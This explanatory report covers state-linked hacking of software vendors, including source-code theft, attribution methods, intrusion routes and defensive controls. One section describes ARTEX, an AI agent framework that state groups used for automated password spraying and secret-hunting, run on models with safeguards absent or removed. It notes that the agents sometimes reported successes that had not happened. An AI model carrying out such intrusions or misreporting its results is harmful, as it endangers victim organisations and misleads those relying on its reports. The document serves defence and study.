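# State-linked intrusions into software vendors and the theft of source code

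## What source-code theft by state-linked groups is, and how it is attributed

Source code is the human-readable text of a program, from which a company builds the version that runs on its customers' machines. Since at least 2009, hacking groups that work for or with governments have broken into the makers of widely used software and copied their source code, often along with lists of unfixed flaws and the passwords and keys that developers store with it. Much of what the groups learn from this espionage concerns the software maker's customers. For example, a firewall's source code describes equipment used by banks, ministries and other software companies.

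"State-linked" describes a group that a named source judges, with a stated degree of confidence, to be working for, directed by or aligned with a government. The definition refers to a source's judgement because almost everything the public knows about who carried out these thefts is somebody's assessment.

### From a developer's laptop to a customer's machine

A customer of a firm that makes firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering and leaving a network, might report that a certain malformed message crashes the device. An engineer then records how to trigger the crash in the bug tracker, the firm's database of known faults. Until the fix ships, anyone who reads that entry can learn how to attack any of the firm's customers.

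A developer then copies the current code to a laptop from the repository, where the team stores its source code and the history of every change. The developer edits a dozen lines and sends them back, and a colleague reviews and approves them. Many firms use hosted services for this work. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2024) described one such service, GitHub, as combining code storage, version history, issue tracking and code review. A single stolen login may therefore give an intruder access to both the code and the list of its bugs.

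Next the build system, a set of machines and scripts, turns the text into the finished product. People can read the finished product only with great effort, which is a large part of why the source is worth stealing. To sign the product, the vendor uses a program that computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs that fingerprint with the code-signing key, a private key that only the vendor should hold. The signed file then goes onto the update server. The customer's firewall downloads it, checks the signature against the vendor's public key, and installs it.

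A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it with the vendor's key, but not whether anyone tampered with the code before then. If an intruder adds malicious code to the repository or the build system, the resulting file still gets the vendor's genuine signature, as customers of the network-software maker SolarWinds learned in 2020. An intruder can also copy the signing key and use it to sign their own files.

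### Copying, altering, and going through the vendor to its customers

News reports tend to use "breach" for three different acts: copying a vendor's code, altering it, and using the vendor's access to get into its customers' systems. Each act leaves different evidence, and proving one does not prove the others.

Stealing source code leaves the original in place, so the evidence is in logs that record which account downloaded which repository and how much data then left the network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) described intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had investigated since March 2025. In several of them, the intruders logged in to internal code stores with valid credentials and downloaded repositories as ZIP archives, so their activity there looked much like a developer's.

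Sometimes the evidence of a theft comes from the thief. In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP offered GitHub's own source code for sale for at least $50,000. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Breached* (2026), GitHub called the group's figure of about 3,800 internal repositories "directionally consistent" with its investigation. GitHub also said it had no evidence of impact on customer information stored outside those repositories. The company had found the copying but was still investigating whether customers were harmed.

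Evidence that intruders altered code includes a change that nobody at the vendor made, or a product that does not match its source. The current files can be misleading because intruders can restore them after an attack. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) ("The attack has gone beyond GitHub"), reported on a campaign of 10 to 12 November 2026 in which intruders used 4,833 hijacked accounts to put malicious changes into 8,093 repositories, then restored the repositories after the code had run. One malicious file appeared at 14:01 and was gone by 14:05. Anyone who inspected that repository's files at 14:06 would have found nothing wrong, so investigators need the record of past changes and logins.

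When an intruder reaches customers through a vendor, most of the evidence lies with the customers, in logins from the vendor's accounts or through its support tools. The breach that ConnectWise, a maker of remote-support software, disclosed in 2025 raised concern about this kind of intrusion. Mandiant's researchers told CyberScoop that the BRICKSTORM intruders had used their access at technology firms to enter "downstream" customers, and that a great many victims did not yet know they had been breached. The researchers would not describe those customers, so outsiders have to rely on Mandiant's account of the downstream intrusions.

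### Operation Aurora

The first widely known case ran from about the middle of 2009 to that December, and Google disclosed it on 12 January 2010. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that an attack "originating from China" had resulted in the theft of intellectual property, and that attackers had similarly targeted at least twenty other large companies. He did not mention source code or any role of the Chinese government in the attack. Google believed that a primary goal was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers appeared to have accessed only two accounts, and to have seen only details such as creation dates and subject lines.

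The theft of source code came up seven weeks later, on 3 March, when George Kurtz, chief technology officer of the antivirus maker McAfee, said the intruders had stolen code from several of their victims. Mark (2010) reported in *Source Code Likely Lifted in Google Attacks* that Kurtz put the number of breached companies at 30 or more, perhaps as many as 100, and that the intruders had often targeted the software that runs the code repositories. In a session CRN covered in *RSA*, Kurtz said many firms guarded their financial systems closely but left their code open to anyone already inside the network.

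Kurtz was more cautious about whether the intruders had altered code. He said they could have changed it without the companies' knowledge, but investigators had found no evidence that they did. In remarks printed by the trade magazine CIO, he also said that most companies did little logging around their source code. Without logs, investigators will usually find no evidence of changes even if someone made them.

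McAfee and Perforce, whose repository software Google used, disagreed about how the attackers got in. According to CRN, McAfee said that bugs in the Perforce product had given them easy access. Perforce (2010) replied that the intruders had first taken over employees' computers and then posed as legitimate users, and that McAfee had not determined that the bugs played any role. CIO also reported that the bugs had little to do with the actual attacks. Perforce had an obvious interest in defending its product, but its account is more plausible because an intruder with a developer's login does not need to exploit a bug.

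The New York Times reported in April 2010 that the thieves had taken the code of Gaia, the system that controlled logins to nearly all of Google's web services. The claim is specific and believable, but it rests on one unnamed source, "a person with direct knowledge of the investigation". According to *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*, IEEE Spectrum's summary of the story, the intruders took no passwords but gained control of a repository that the developers used. The fear was that they would study the code for a weakness unknown to Google.

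Current and former US officials later said that the intruders had also reached a Google database with years of information about American surveillance orders (The Japan Times, 2013). Those orders could have shown Chinese intelligence which of its agents the United States was watching.

### Why states do it

One intrusion can serve several purposes, as the surveillance database shows. The most likely purpose of stealing source code is to find flaws in it. Yoder and colleagues wrote that the data in the BRICKSTORM cases could help attackers develop zero-days, which are attacks on flaws for which the vendor has no fix yet. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told SecurityWeek that the intruders were taking proprietary code for enterprise technologies that many other companies use. A second purpose is to reach those companies through the vendor. A third is to obtain the technology, which a state may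 want for its own industry.

Investigators mostly infer these purposes from the choice of victim, which is not always enough to establish them. When suspected Chinese hackers broke into a firm that handled hardware logistics for the security vendor SentinelOne, SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke* left open whether their target was that firm or the companies it served. McAfee's *Revealed*, a 2011 white paper on a long campaign against more than 70 organisations, listed source code and bug databases among the stolen material and said that what had happened to that material was "still largely an open question".

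North Korea's main purpose is to make money. Its operatives take remote programming jobs under false names and send the pay home. GitLab, a code-hosting company, found that one North Korean team had created at least 135 fake identities. Biometric Update's *Github reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* (the headline names the wrong company) reports that GitLab also found that those identities gained access to at least 48 private codebases, and that a separate cell earned $1.64 million between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. Programmers are given this kind of access to do their jobs, so it does not prove that the workers took the code.

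The *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report*, by the security company CrowdStrike (2026), has the most current figures, which cover April 2025 to March 2026. CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies to groups linked to China. It attributed 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations, in which a person types commands live, to a single North Korean group it calls Famous Chollima. The two percentages add up to 105%, so they are shares of different totals. Criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on-keyboard operations against the sector, so Famous Chollima accounts for at most about a sixth of them.

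CrowdStrike uses "technology companies" to mean makers of hardware, semiconductors and software, along with IT services and consulting firms, as TechInformed noted. It counts intrusions rather than thefts of code, and it sells protection against them. CrowdStrike headlined its 9 June press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", but on its summary page it calls AI capabilities only "likely a high-value target", which is a better guide to what its analysts know. In a passage quoted by CoinGeek, CrowdStrike thought two motives probably overlap for Russia and Iran, gaining access for later intelligence operations and helping domestic technology.

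In one case in the report, another North Korean group, Stardust Chollima, compromised Axios by altering its code. Axios is a free component that programmers download 100 million times a week, and CrowdStrike thinks the compromise likely exposed millions of downstream users.

### How investigators name a culprit

Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, distinguishes between attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) argued that identifying the party ultimately responsible is largely a legal and political question as well as a factual one. Technical evidence is strongest for identifying the machine and weakest for identifying the government behind the intrusion.

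The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how investigators usually attribute an intrusion. They examine the intruders' techniques, malware, and infrastructure (the servers used to send commands). They also infer what they can about intent from the choice of victims, check it against outside reporting, and test rival explanations. Governments can also use signals intelligence (intercepted communications).

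Each kind of evidence has a known weakness. Different groups can use the same tools. Cisco Talos (2024) linked an intrusion at a Taiwanese research institute to the Chinese group APT41 partly through a program called ShadowPad, but several Chinese groups buy ShadowPad, so its presence is stronger evidence of the country than of the group. Attackers can also use someone else's infrastructure. During the Aurora dispute, China's official news agency, Xinhua, argued that foreign hackers take over poorly protected Chinese computers and so appear to be Chinese, according to The Independent's *China hits back at Google hacking claims*. The argument was self-serving but correct about infrastructure. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* advises analysts to assume that some signals are faked and to give most weight to habits that persist across campaigns.

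Working hours are one such habit. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied virtual machines mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. Singapore and Perth share that time zone, so working hours are useful only alongside other evidence. Yoder and colleagues described the intruders as "suspected China-nexus" and used their own label, UNC5221, for the main group. They declined to treat it as the same group as Silk Typhoon, a name others had used for it.

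Investigators occasionally obtain the commands that operators sent. IBC World News' *Cyberattacks target Taiwan's major political parties again* reports that the Israeli firm Apiiro decoded more than 80,000 commands that an operation called ShadowCloud had sent through public GitHub repositories. The operators had requested internal papers from Taiwan's three main parties and files from drone suppliers. Such requests are much better evidence of whom the operation served than a server address is. Even so, the operation was publicly described only as "suspected" of links to China.

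The Congressional Research Service gives three grades of confidence, taken from US intelligence guidance:

- High confidence means beyond a reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative.
- Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible.
- Low confidence means that the evidence points to a particular actor and has significant gaps.

It also ranks the sources of a claim. US court findings, indictments and official statements come first, followed by security firms, press reports that rely on unnamed officials, and finally the victims' own claims. This order somewhat undervalues the evidence of victims, who hold the logs, but it reasonably reflects how well an outsider can check each source.

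Breached companies often blame a "nation-state" without saying which one. The Congressional Research Service points out that private firms usually have no access to signals intelligence, and that even security companies have generally preferred to name a group they track and leave the country out. A victim is in no better position, and presumably sees little to gain from accusing a government by name. In October 2025, the network-equipment maker F5 attributed a breach to "nation-state" hackers without naming the country. Bloomberg's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said the hackers were Chinese.

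Official accusations can also be hard to check. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared political accusations by several governments and found that they only occasionally mentioned technical evidence and rarely gave a level of confidence. The Congressional Research Service says the evidence behind official accusations is usually public, but that is true of indictments rather than of these political accusations.

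China denies the accusations. In January 2010 a ministry spokesperson called the claim of government involvement in Aurora "groundless", according to Dark Reading's *China Denies Attacking Google*. In June 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to CrowdStrike's report by rejecting "vilification and smears". Such denials are weak evidence either way, because a government would issue them whether or not the accusations were true.

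### Contractors, criminals and unknown authors

Private contractors that hack for a government fit the term "state-linked" fairly easily. In February 2024 someone posted internal files of i-Soon, a private Chinese security company, on GitHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, judged the leak genuine with high confidence and found links to earlier Chinese espionage campaigns. According to TechRadar's *Massive leak reveals extent of China's foreign hacking activities*, the company's client page listed China's Ministry of Public Security and regional security bureaus, and one document reportedly put the fee for data from a foreign economy ministry at $55,000.

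Intrusions by criminals with state ties are harder to attribute. APT41 spies for the Chinese state and also steals for profit, so linking an intrusion to the group does not show whether it was acting for the state. Analysts have to look at what the intruders took. Theft of a firewall's source code suggests spying for the state, while theft of game currency or payment data suggests the group was acting for its own profit.

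TeamPCP's theft from GitHub falls outside the term "state-linked" because no named source has tied the group to a government. The term describes only who stole the code, so a government could still end up with it. TeamPCP promised to sell to a single buyer and then destroy its own copy, and that buyer could be an intelligence service.

Some breaches have not been attributed to any named group. CrowdStrike ascribed the Glassworm malware, whose operators altered 350 GitHub repositories, to an "unknown threat actor", and iXBT named no author for the far larger campaign of November 2026. Scale and skill are poor evidence of state involvement, since criminals now also carry out large, skilled attacks. The author is best recorded as unknown until a named source makes an attribution.

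## How intruders get into a vendor's development systems, and what stops each route

Investigators can often work out how intruders got in even when they cannot identify them. Most of the break-ins described here started from a working login that gave access to far more than it should have. Few depended on a previously unknown flaw.

### Guessed passwords

Login systems usually lock an account after several wrong passwords. Attackers avoid this by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on each of many accounts. In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard used this method to guess the password of an old test account at Microsoft. The US and British governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The password was enough to log in because the account didn't require a second factor, such as a code from a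 phone.

The account belonged to a test environment separate from Microsoft's corporate systems. Microsoft explained how the intruders moved from one to the other in guidance for investigators published on 25 January 2024. Programs have identities in Microsoft's cloud, as people do, and an old test application still had powerful permissions in the corporate environment. The intruders took control of that application, created more applications, and used the old one to grant the new ones a permission that gives access to every mailbox in an organisation. They then read the email of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal teams. Microsoft said they were at first looking for what the company knew about Midnight Blizzard.

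On 8 March 2024, Microsoft said the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some of the company's source-code repositories and internal systems. The email contained secrets (passwords, tokens or keys that grant access), some of which customers and Microsoft staff had sent to each other. Microsoft did not say which repositories the group had entered. It said it had found no evidence that the intruders had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

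Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. The password guessing was hard to detect because the intruders made few attempts, aimed them at a small number of accounts and routed them through home internet connections. Their later steps were more conspicuous. They created new applications, used a new user account to approve them, and gave them access to every mailbox, which hardly any application needs. An alert when the applications gained that access would probably have been the earliest clear warning.

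A second login factor would have stopped this entry, and Microsoft said its current rules would require one if a team set up the same environment today. The over-privileged application still looks like the worse failing, because password guessing will succeed somewhere if the attacker makes enough attempts. The Hacker News' *Azure CLI Password Spray Hits at Least 78 Microsoft Accounts* (2026) describes a campaign that made more than 81 million login attempts between 12 and 26 June 2026 and broke into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations, or about one account per million attempts. A large company should expect to lose an account occasionally and should limit what any one account can reach.

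### Network appliances that cannot run monitoring software

Most companies install monitoring software on their laptops and servers. It records what each program does and raises an alarm if a program behaves like malware. Companies generally cannot install it on firewalls, remote-access gateways or the servers that manage virtual machines (computers simulated in software), because the makers of those products do not allow it. An intruder who stays on such a device avoids the company's main means of detecting intruders.

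BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return when they like, and its operators install it mainly on devices of this kind. Yoder and colleagues found in September 2025 that the average dwell time, from entry to discovery, was 393 days. Many companies delete their logs sooner than that, so in many cases Mandiant could not tell how the intruders had first got in. In at least one case they had used a zero-day.

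From the first device, the intruders used valid credentials to log in to the server that manages the victim's virtual machines. There they could copy a whole machine, such as one that held the company's password vault, and take files from the copy without switching it on, so the monitoring software inside it never ran. They also read the mail of developers and system administrators, in some cases through the same kind of application permission that Midnight Blizzard had used. At one victim, after the investigation had started, they planted a new copy of the backdoor with a timer that kept it silent for months.

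On 4 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and Canada's Centre for Cyber Security attributed BRICKSTORM to Chinese state-sponsored actors, a link Google had earlier described only as "suspected". In one case the agencies described, the intruders had access to the victim's network from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025. They copied the cryptographic keys of a server that confirms users' identities to other systems. Anyone with those keys can forge logins, so changing passwords alone would not have shut the intruders out.

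Google reported in February 2026 that a suspected Chinese group had been exploiting a flaw in a Dell data-recovery product since at least mid-2024. In September 2025, when Google first reported on the campaign, the group began replacing its copies of BRICKSTORM with a newer backdoor called GRIMBOLT. Google could not tell whether the group had planned the change or was reacting to investigators. A company that searches only for BRICKSTORM's known files may miss GRIMBOLT.

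A backdoor has to communicate, and its traffic stands out on an appliance. A firewall or management server normally contacts its maker for updates and little else, so a connection to an unfamiliar address is worth investigating. Blocking all outgoing connections from these devices except those to the maker would have cut off many copies of BRICKSTORM. Prompt patching closes known flaws but does not stop a zero-day. Companies also need to copy the devices' logs to a separate system and keep them for well over a year, because the average intrusion lasts a year and four weeks.

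### Engineers' laptops

A DevOps engineer runs the systems that build, test and release software, so the engineer's laptop may hold logins to most of them. The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026) reports that Jade Sleet, a North Korean group, broke into an Indian IT services company through such an engineer's MacBook. SentinelOne, which published the case in September 2026, said the campaign uses fake job interviews. The group impersonates a company and asks the candidate to work on a GitHub coding project that looks like ordinary infrastructure work for that company. One file in the project points to a server the group controls, so setting up the project in the normal way downloads malicious code to the candidate's laptop.

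This approach is well suited to engineers because they are often asked to complete coding tasks for job interviews, and few will tell their employer's security team that they are looking for another job.

SentinelOne identified two backdoors in the intrusion, FLATROOF and ROOFDECK. FLATROOF collects browser data, command history and a copy of the Mac's password store. ROOFDECK lets the operators run commands and move to other machines, and accepts only commands signed with their private key. FLATROOF communicates through the messaging service Telegram and ROOFDECK through Nostr, a decentralised messaging protocol, so that traffic is a useful sign of compromise at companies whose staff use neither.

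Jade Sleet is best known for stealing cryptocurrency, but according to SentinelOne the Indian company had no ties to cryptocurrency. GitHub had warned in July 2023 that the group also targets vendors used by cryptocurrency firms. In early 2025 the group stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after compromising the development environment of Safe{Wallet}, whose wallet software Bybit used. Access to a developer's machine can be worth far more than the code on it. None of this shows whether the intruders also copied code.

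A second login factor gives less protection here, because malware on the laptop can use sessions that the engineer has already opened. Engineers should run outside code only on a disposable virtual machine that holds no company logins. Access tokens, strings of characters that let a person or program into a service without a fresh login, should expire within hours so that stolen copies soon stop working. Companies should run monitoring software on Macs as well as Windows machines. These measures also limit the damage from a poisoned package, in which malicious code arrives inside a component that developers already trust. This happened with Axios on 31 March 2026, in a compromise that Microsoft attributed to the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet.

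### Workers hired under false names

Companies that hire North Korean IT workers issue them a laptop and a login to the repositories, so the workers do not need to break in. GitLab found that one team had gained access to at least 48 private codebases, but left open whether anyone had copied them. In a public notice of 23 January 2025, the FBI said that North Korean workers had copied companies' repositories to their own profiles and personal cloud accounts. It said that some workers, after being discovered, had demanded a ransom for the stolen code and in some instances had published it.

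In June 2025, the US Justice Department said that conspirators in one scheme had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the employers' laptops in their homes and attached devices that let people overseas operate them, so the logins came from American addresses. Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, a conspirator abroad used a company laptop to open files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included technical data controlled under US arms-export rules.

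Programmers copy repositories as part of their normal work, so better signs of theft are downloads unrelated to the person's assigned work, transfers to a personal account, remote-control equipment on a company laptop, and a request to send that laptop somewhere other than the employee's home. In July 2024, monitoring software at KnowBe4, a security-training company, raised an alarm when a new employee hired under a false identity tried to load malware, and the company caught them about 25 minutes later. Someone who quietly copied code they had permission to read would not have set off that alarm.

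KnowBe4 had interviewed that employee by video four times and run a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. Meeting the person and inspecting the original identity document would have been harder to defeat. After hiring, the main protection is to give new staff access only to the repositories they need for their current work.

### Exposed build servers

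A build server needs to read the source code, and it often stores the secrets a vendor uses to sign and publish its product. JetBrains makes TeamCity, a widely used program for running build servers. In September 2023, JetBrains fixed a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a TeamCity server take control of it without logging in.

The SVR began exploiting the flaw that same month, according to a joint advisory that American, British and Polish agencies issued on 13 December 2023. The agencies had identified a few dozen affected companies in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, and more than a hundred compromised devices. The victims included makers of software for billing, medical devices and video games, which suggests that the SVR took whatever vulnerable servers it found. The agencies had seen no sign that the SVR had used this access to reach the companies' customers, as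 it had with similar access at SolarWinds, but they thought it was probably still preparing.

Microsoft reported in October 2023 that two North Korean groups, Diamond Sleet and Onyx Sleet, had been exploiting the same flaw since early that month. A vendor that waited for its normal monthly updates to install the fix may well have been too late.

A second login factor does not protect against a flaw that bypasses the login. Keeping the server off the public internet would have stopped these intruders from reaching it directly and given the vendor time to install the fix. The signs of this kind of intrusion are new administrator accounts and programs that the build server started outside any build. Vendors need to look for these signs even after patching, because the fix does not remove intruders who are already inside.

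### One breach from entry to discovery

*Supply chain attack* (2026), by the Russian company Kaspersky's industrial-security team, Kaspersky ICS CERT, describes a breach in which intruders reached both the build system and the code-signing server of a software developer. The developer contacted the team in June 2025 after noticing repeated attempts to connect to its system administrators' computers from accounts that had no legitimate reason to do so.

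The intruders entered through a Linux server that staff used for remote work. The server accepted SSH connections, a standard form of remote login, from anywhere on the internet. It also allowed a service account, one that belongs to a program rather than a person, to log in with only a username and password. Over the next several days the intruders used the server to map the company's internal network and look for its internal websites.

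At this stage, the intruders browsed the web through the victim's server, where the company blocked many sites, and the server logged their failed attempts. They later deleted the log, but Kaspersky ICS CERT recovered part of it. They had tried to open manuals for the victim's kinds of equipment, including VMware's management server, MikroTik network devices and QNAP storage. They had also looked up a database of known flaws and the documentation of Dependency-Track, a tool developers use to track the components in their software. They were apparently learning the network as they went.

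By the time the developer noticed, the intruders controlled nearly everything, including the central directory of accounts, the mail system, the virtual machines, the network equipment, the backups, the security systems and the tool that automatically configures the company's servers. They could have used the build and signing servers to ship malicious code under the developer's genuine signature. Kaspersky ICS CERT believes that the attack was heading toward this and that the developer stopped it in time. Part of its reasoning is that the group usually destroys its victims' systems with ransomware and boasts about it on Telegram, but here it had only set up more ways to get back in.

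The group, BO Team or Black Owl, may not count as "state-linked". Kaspersky ICS CERT compares it to hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. The group presents itself as pro-Ukrainian, and Ukraine's military intelligence service has publicised its attacks, including one in January 2024 on Planeta, a Russian state centre that processes satellite data. This is reasonable evidence that the group is aligned with Ukraine's government, but it does not establish that the government directed this intrusion. Kaspersky, as a Russian company, is also not neutral in the conflict.

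Requiring a cryptographic key for remote logins, or accepting them only through a private gateway, would probably have kept the intruders out. The more serious weakness was that they could reach the signing server from a server used for general remote work. A vendor can keep its signing key in a separate device that signs only approved builds and accepts connections from only one machine. An intruder who controls the build can still get malicious code signed, but only by going through a step that the vendor can check.

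### Automated intrusions

BO Team spent days exploring by hand. Attackers can now give much of that work to AI agents, language models that are given a goal and a set of tools and choose their own steps. The most widely reported such system, ARTEX, is a framework for penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse. By then others had copied it, and the company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). The Chinese security company ThreatBook has since claimed ownership of ARTEX and sells a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

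The operator of ARTEX names a target and describes the aim in ordinary language. As Cybersecurity360's *Artex* explains, one agent breaks the aim into goals that the system can verify. A planner reads a shared map of everything found so far and hands out short tasks. Workers carry these out with well-known hacking tools and add their findings to the map. Each new finding prompts the planner to issue more tasks, and another agent writes up the confirmed flaws. The techniques are old, but ARTEX lets an operator pursue many targets at once without supervising each step.

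Attackers can swap one language model for another, so no single AI company can see or stop all of the activity. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) found that attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek, which showed no sign of refusing requests framed as penetration testing. Some operators use models with the safeguards removed.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that have used the framework:

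- Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, which are Chinese.
- Storm-0940, which is aligned with the Chinese state.
- Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which are North Korean.
- Storm-3358, whose status is disputed.

Infosecurity Magazine counts Storm-3358 among the Chinese groups. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) describes it as financially motivated and, citing The Register, as operating from Cambodia. Microsoft said only that its list included both state-sponsored and financially motivated groups, so only five users can safely be counted as state-linked.

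**Storm-0940's password guessing.** The best figures on state-linked use of ARTEX come from a failed campaign. Between 10 and 14 October 2026, Storm-0940 used automated password spraying against 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and no successful ones.

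The group had previously been more patient. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) described how the group used passwords guessed through CovertNetwork-1658, a network of hijacked routers. In about 80% of cases, the network tried each account only once a day. The October campaign averaged about 460 failed logins per account over five days. At least in this instance, automation made the group much easier to notice and no more successful. Microsoft described CovertNetwork-1658 as infrastructure that other groups could also use, although Infosecurity Magazine (2026) treats it as another name for Storm-0940.

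The group gained privileged access in under three hours in intrusions that used application credentials stolen from ConnectWise, though Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives the impression that the guessing achieved this. Microsoft concluded overall that most of the targeting failed but that Storm-0940 gained lasting privileged access "at many organizations in a brief time" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). An attacker can tolerate a high failure rate when each attempt costs almost nothing.

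Developers sometimes leave secrets in published code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets belonging to applications. In one case, an AI agent found such a secret, logged in as the application, and began taking data from the victim's Azure Key Vault within five minutes of starting its search. Azure Key Vault is a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, an error the agent corrected in about 28 seconds.

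Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Help Net Security ties the case to a tool called ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. None of these reports names a group behind it, so although the case is evidence of what such software can do, it doesn't show that a state has used it this way.

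Deleting the secret from the current code does not help much, because a repository keeps the history of every change. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed secrets, planted nine secrets in a test repository and ran an ARTEX agent on it. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight, including one that had been deleted in the change right after it was added. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the instructions did not mention secrets. The model then declined to use what it had found, but an attacker can avoid that restraint by choosing another model.

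Intruders can steal secrets from web servers as well as find them in leaked code. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an automated operation that broke into web servers through a flaw made public in December 2025 and took more than 50,000 secrets from over 400 organisations. It searched specifically for logins to source-code repositories, among other things, and checked which ones still worked.

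The remedy for an exposed secret is to cancel it immediately, before cleaning up the repository's history. Avoiding stored secrets is better still, and Microsoft recommends "managed identities", with which the cloud service confirms an application's identity so that developers have no password to store. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* points out that a second login factor for employees does not stop an intruder who uses an application's credentials, because an application logs in without one. In the attack it describes, the intruder used one application account mainly to map the victim's cloud, and another with broad permissions to delete most of the targeted storage accounts. Locks on individual resources blocked some of the destructive operations.

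By default, ARTEX does not disguise its traffic. It sends bursts of varied requests from one source and retries faster than any person could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", though it expects developers to build stealthier ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers at the security company Check Point examined the control panels of ARTEX operators and found that the agents often failed and sometimes reported successes that had not happened. The same attacks ran on a large scale with little human input and cost a few hundred dollars.

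Ordinary defences also work against it. The FBI recorded that monitoring software blocked attempts to move to the servers that control a network's accounts. It also recorded agents listing the Windows machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software, the same weakness the BRICKSTORM operators exploited on appliances. Decoys seem to work particularly well on agents that try everything they find. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026) ("From reconnaissance to privilege theft in 'just minutes'") reports that Microsoft saw less attack traffic, and very reliable alerts, after placing fake systems and fake secrets. No legitimate user has a reason to touch a fake secret, so a single use justifies an alarm.

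In the five-minute case, an alarm that an analyst read after an hour would have been useless. For secrets and application accounts, the system that detects misuse has to be able to suspend the login automatically, even if this occasionally interrupts a legitimate program.

### Which controls cover the most routes

Narrow permissions and well-kept logs are the only controls in the table below that help with all six routes, though neither keeps an intruder out. Narrow permissions would have left Midnight Blizzard with a worthless test account, and with logs on a separate system, more of BRICKSTORM's victims would have learned how the intruders got in. Short-lived secrets help with four routes. A second login factor is the cheapest way to defeat guessed passwords, but it helps little or not at all once the intruder has an application's credentials, a job at the company or a flaw that bypasses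 the login. An in-person identity check helps only against people hired under false identities, but no other control in the table stops them from getting in.

A control "stops" an intrusion if it would probably have prevented the entry, "slows" it if it limits how far or how fast the intruder gets, and "reveals" it if it produces evidence.

| Control | Guessed password | Exposed secret | Unmonitored appliance | Engineer's laptop | False hire | Exposed build server |
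|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for people and applications | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Logs on a separate system, kept for well over a year | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals |
| Short-lived secrets, or none stored | – | Stops, if the secret has expired | Slows | Slows | – | Slows |
| Second login factor | Stops | – | Slows | Slows | – | – |
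| Monitoring software on laptops and servers | – | – | – | Reveals | Reveals, if the worker uses malware or remote-control tools | Reveals |
| Prompt patching and no open connection to the internet | – | – | Slows | – | – | Stops |
| Identity check in person | – | – | – | – | Stops | – |

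## Finding out what the intruders read and copied

A company that discovers an intruder in its development systems has to work out what they read and copied. Investigators reconstruct this from logs, but the oldest logs are often gone by the time anyone looks. The 2025 breach at F5 is a useful example because F5 published several carefully worded statements about it. F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of devices and programs that distribute traffic for an organisation's applications among its servers and block attacks.

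### What F5 disclosed

According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US investors dated 15 October, the company learned on 9 August 2025 that a "nation-state threat actor" had gained access to some of its systems. The intruders had kept long-term access to the BIG-IP development environment and the engineers' knowledge management platform, an internal library of notes and documents. They copied files containing parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some files also held configuration or implementation details for a small percentage of customers.

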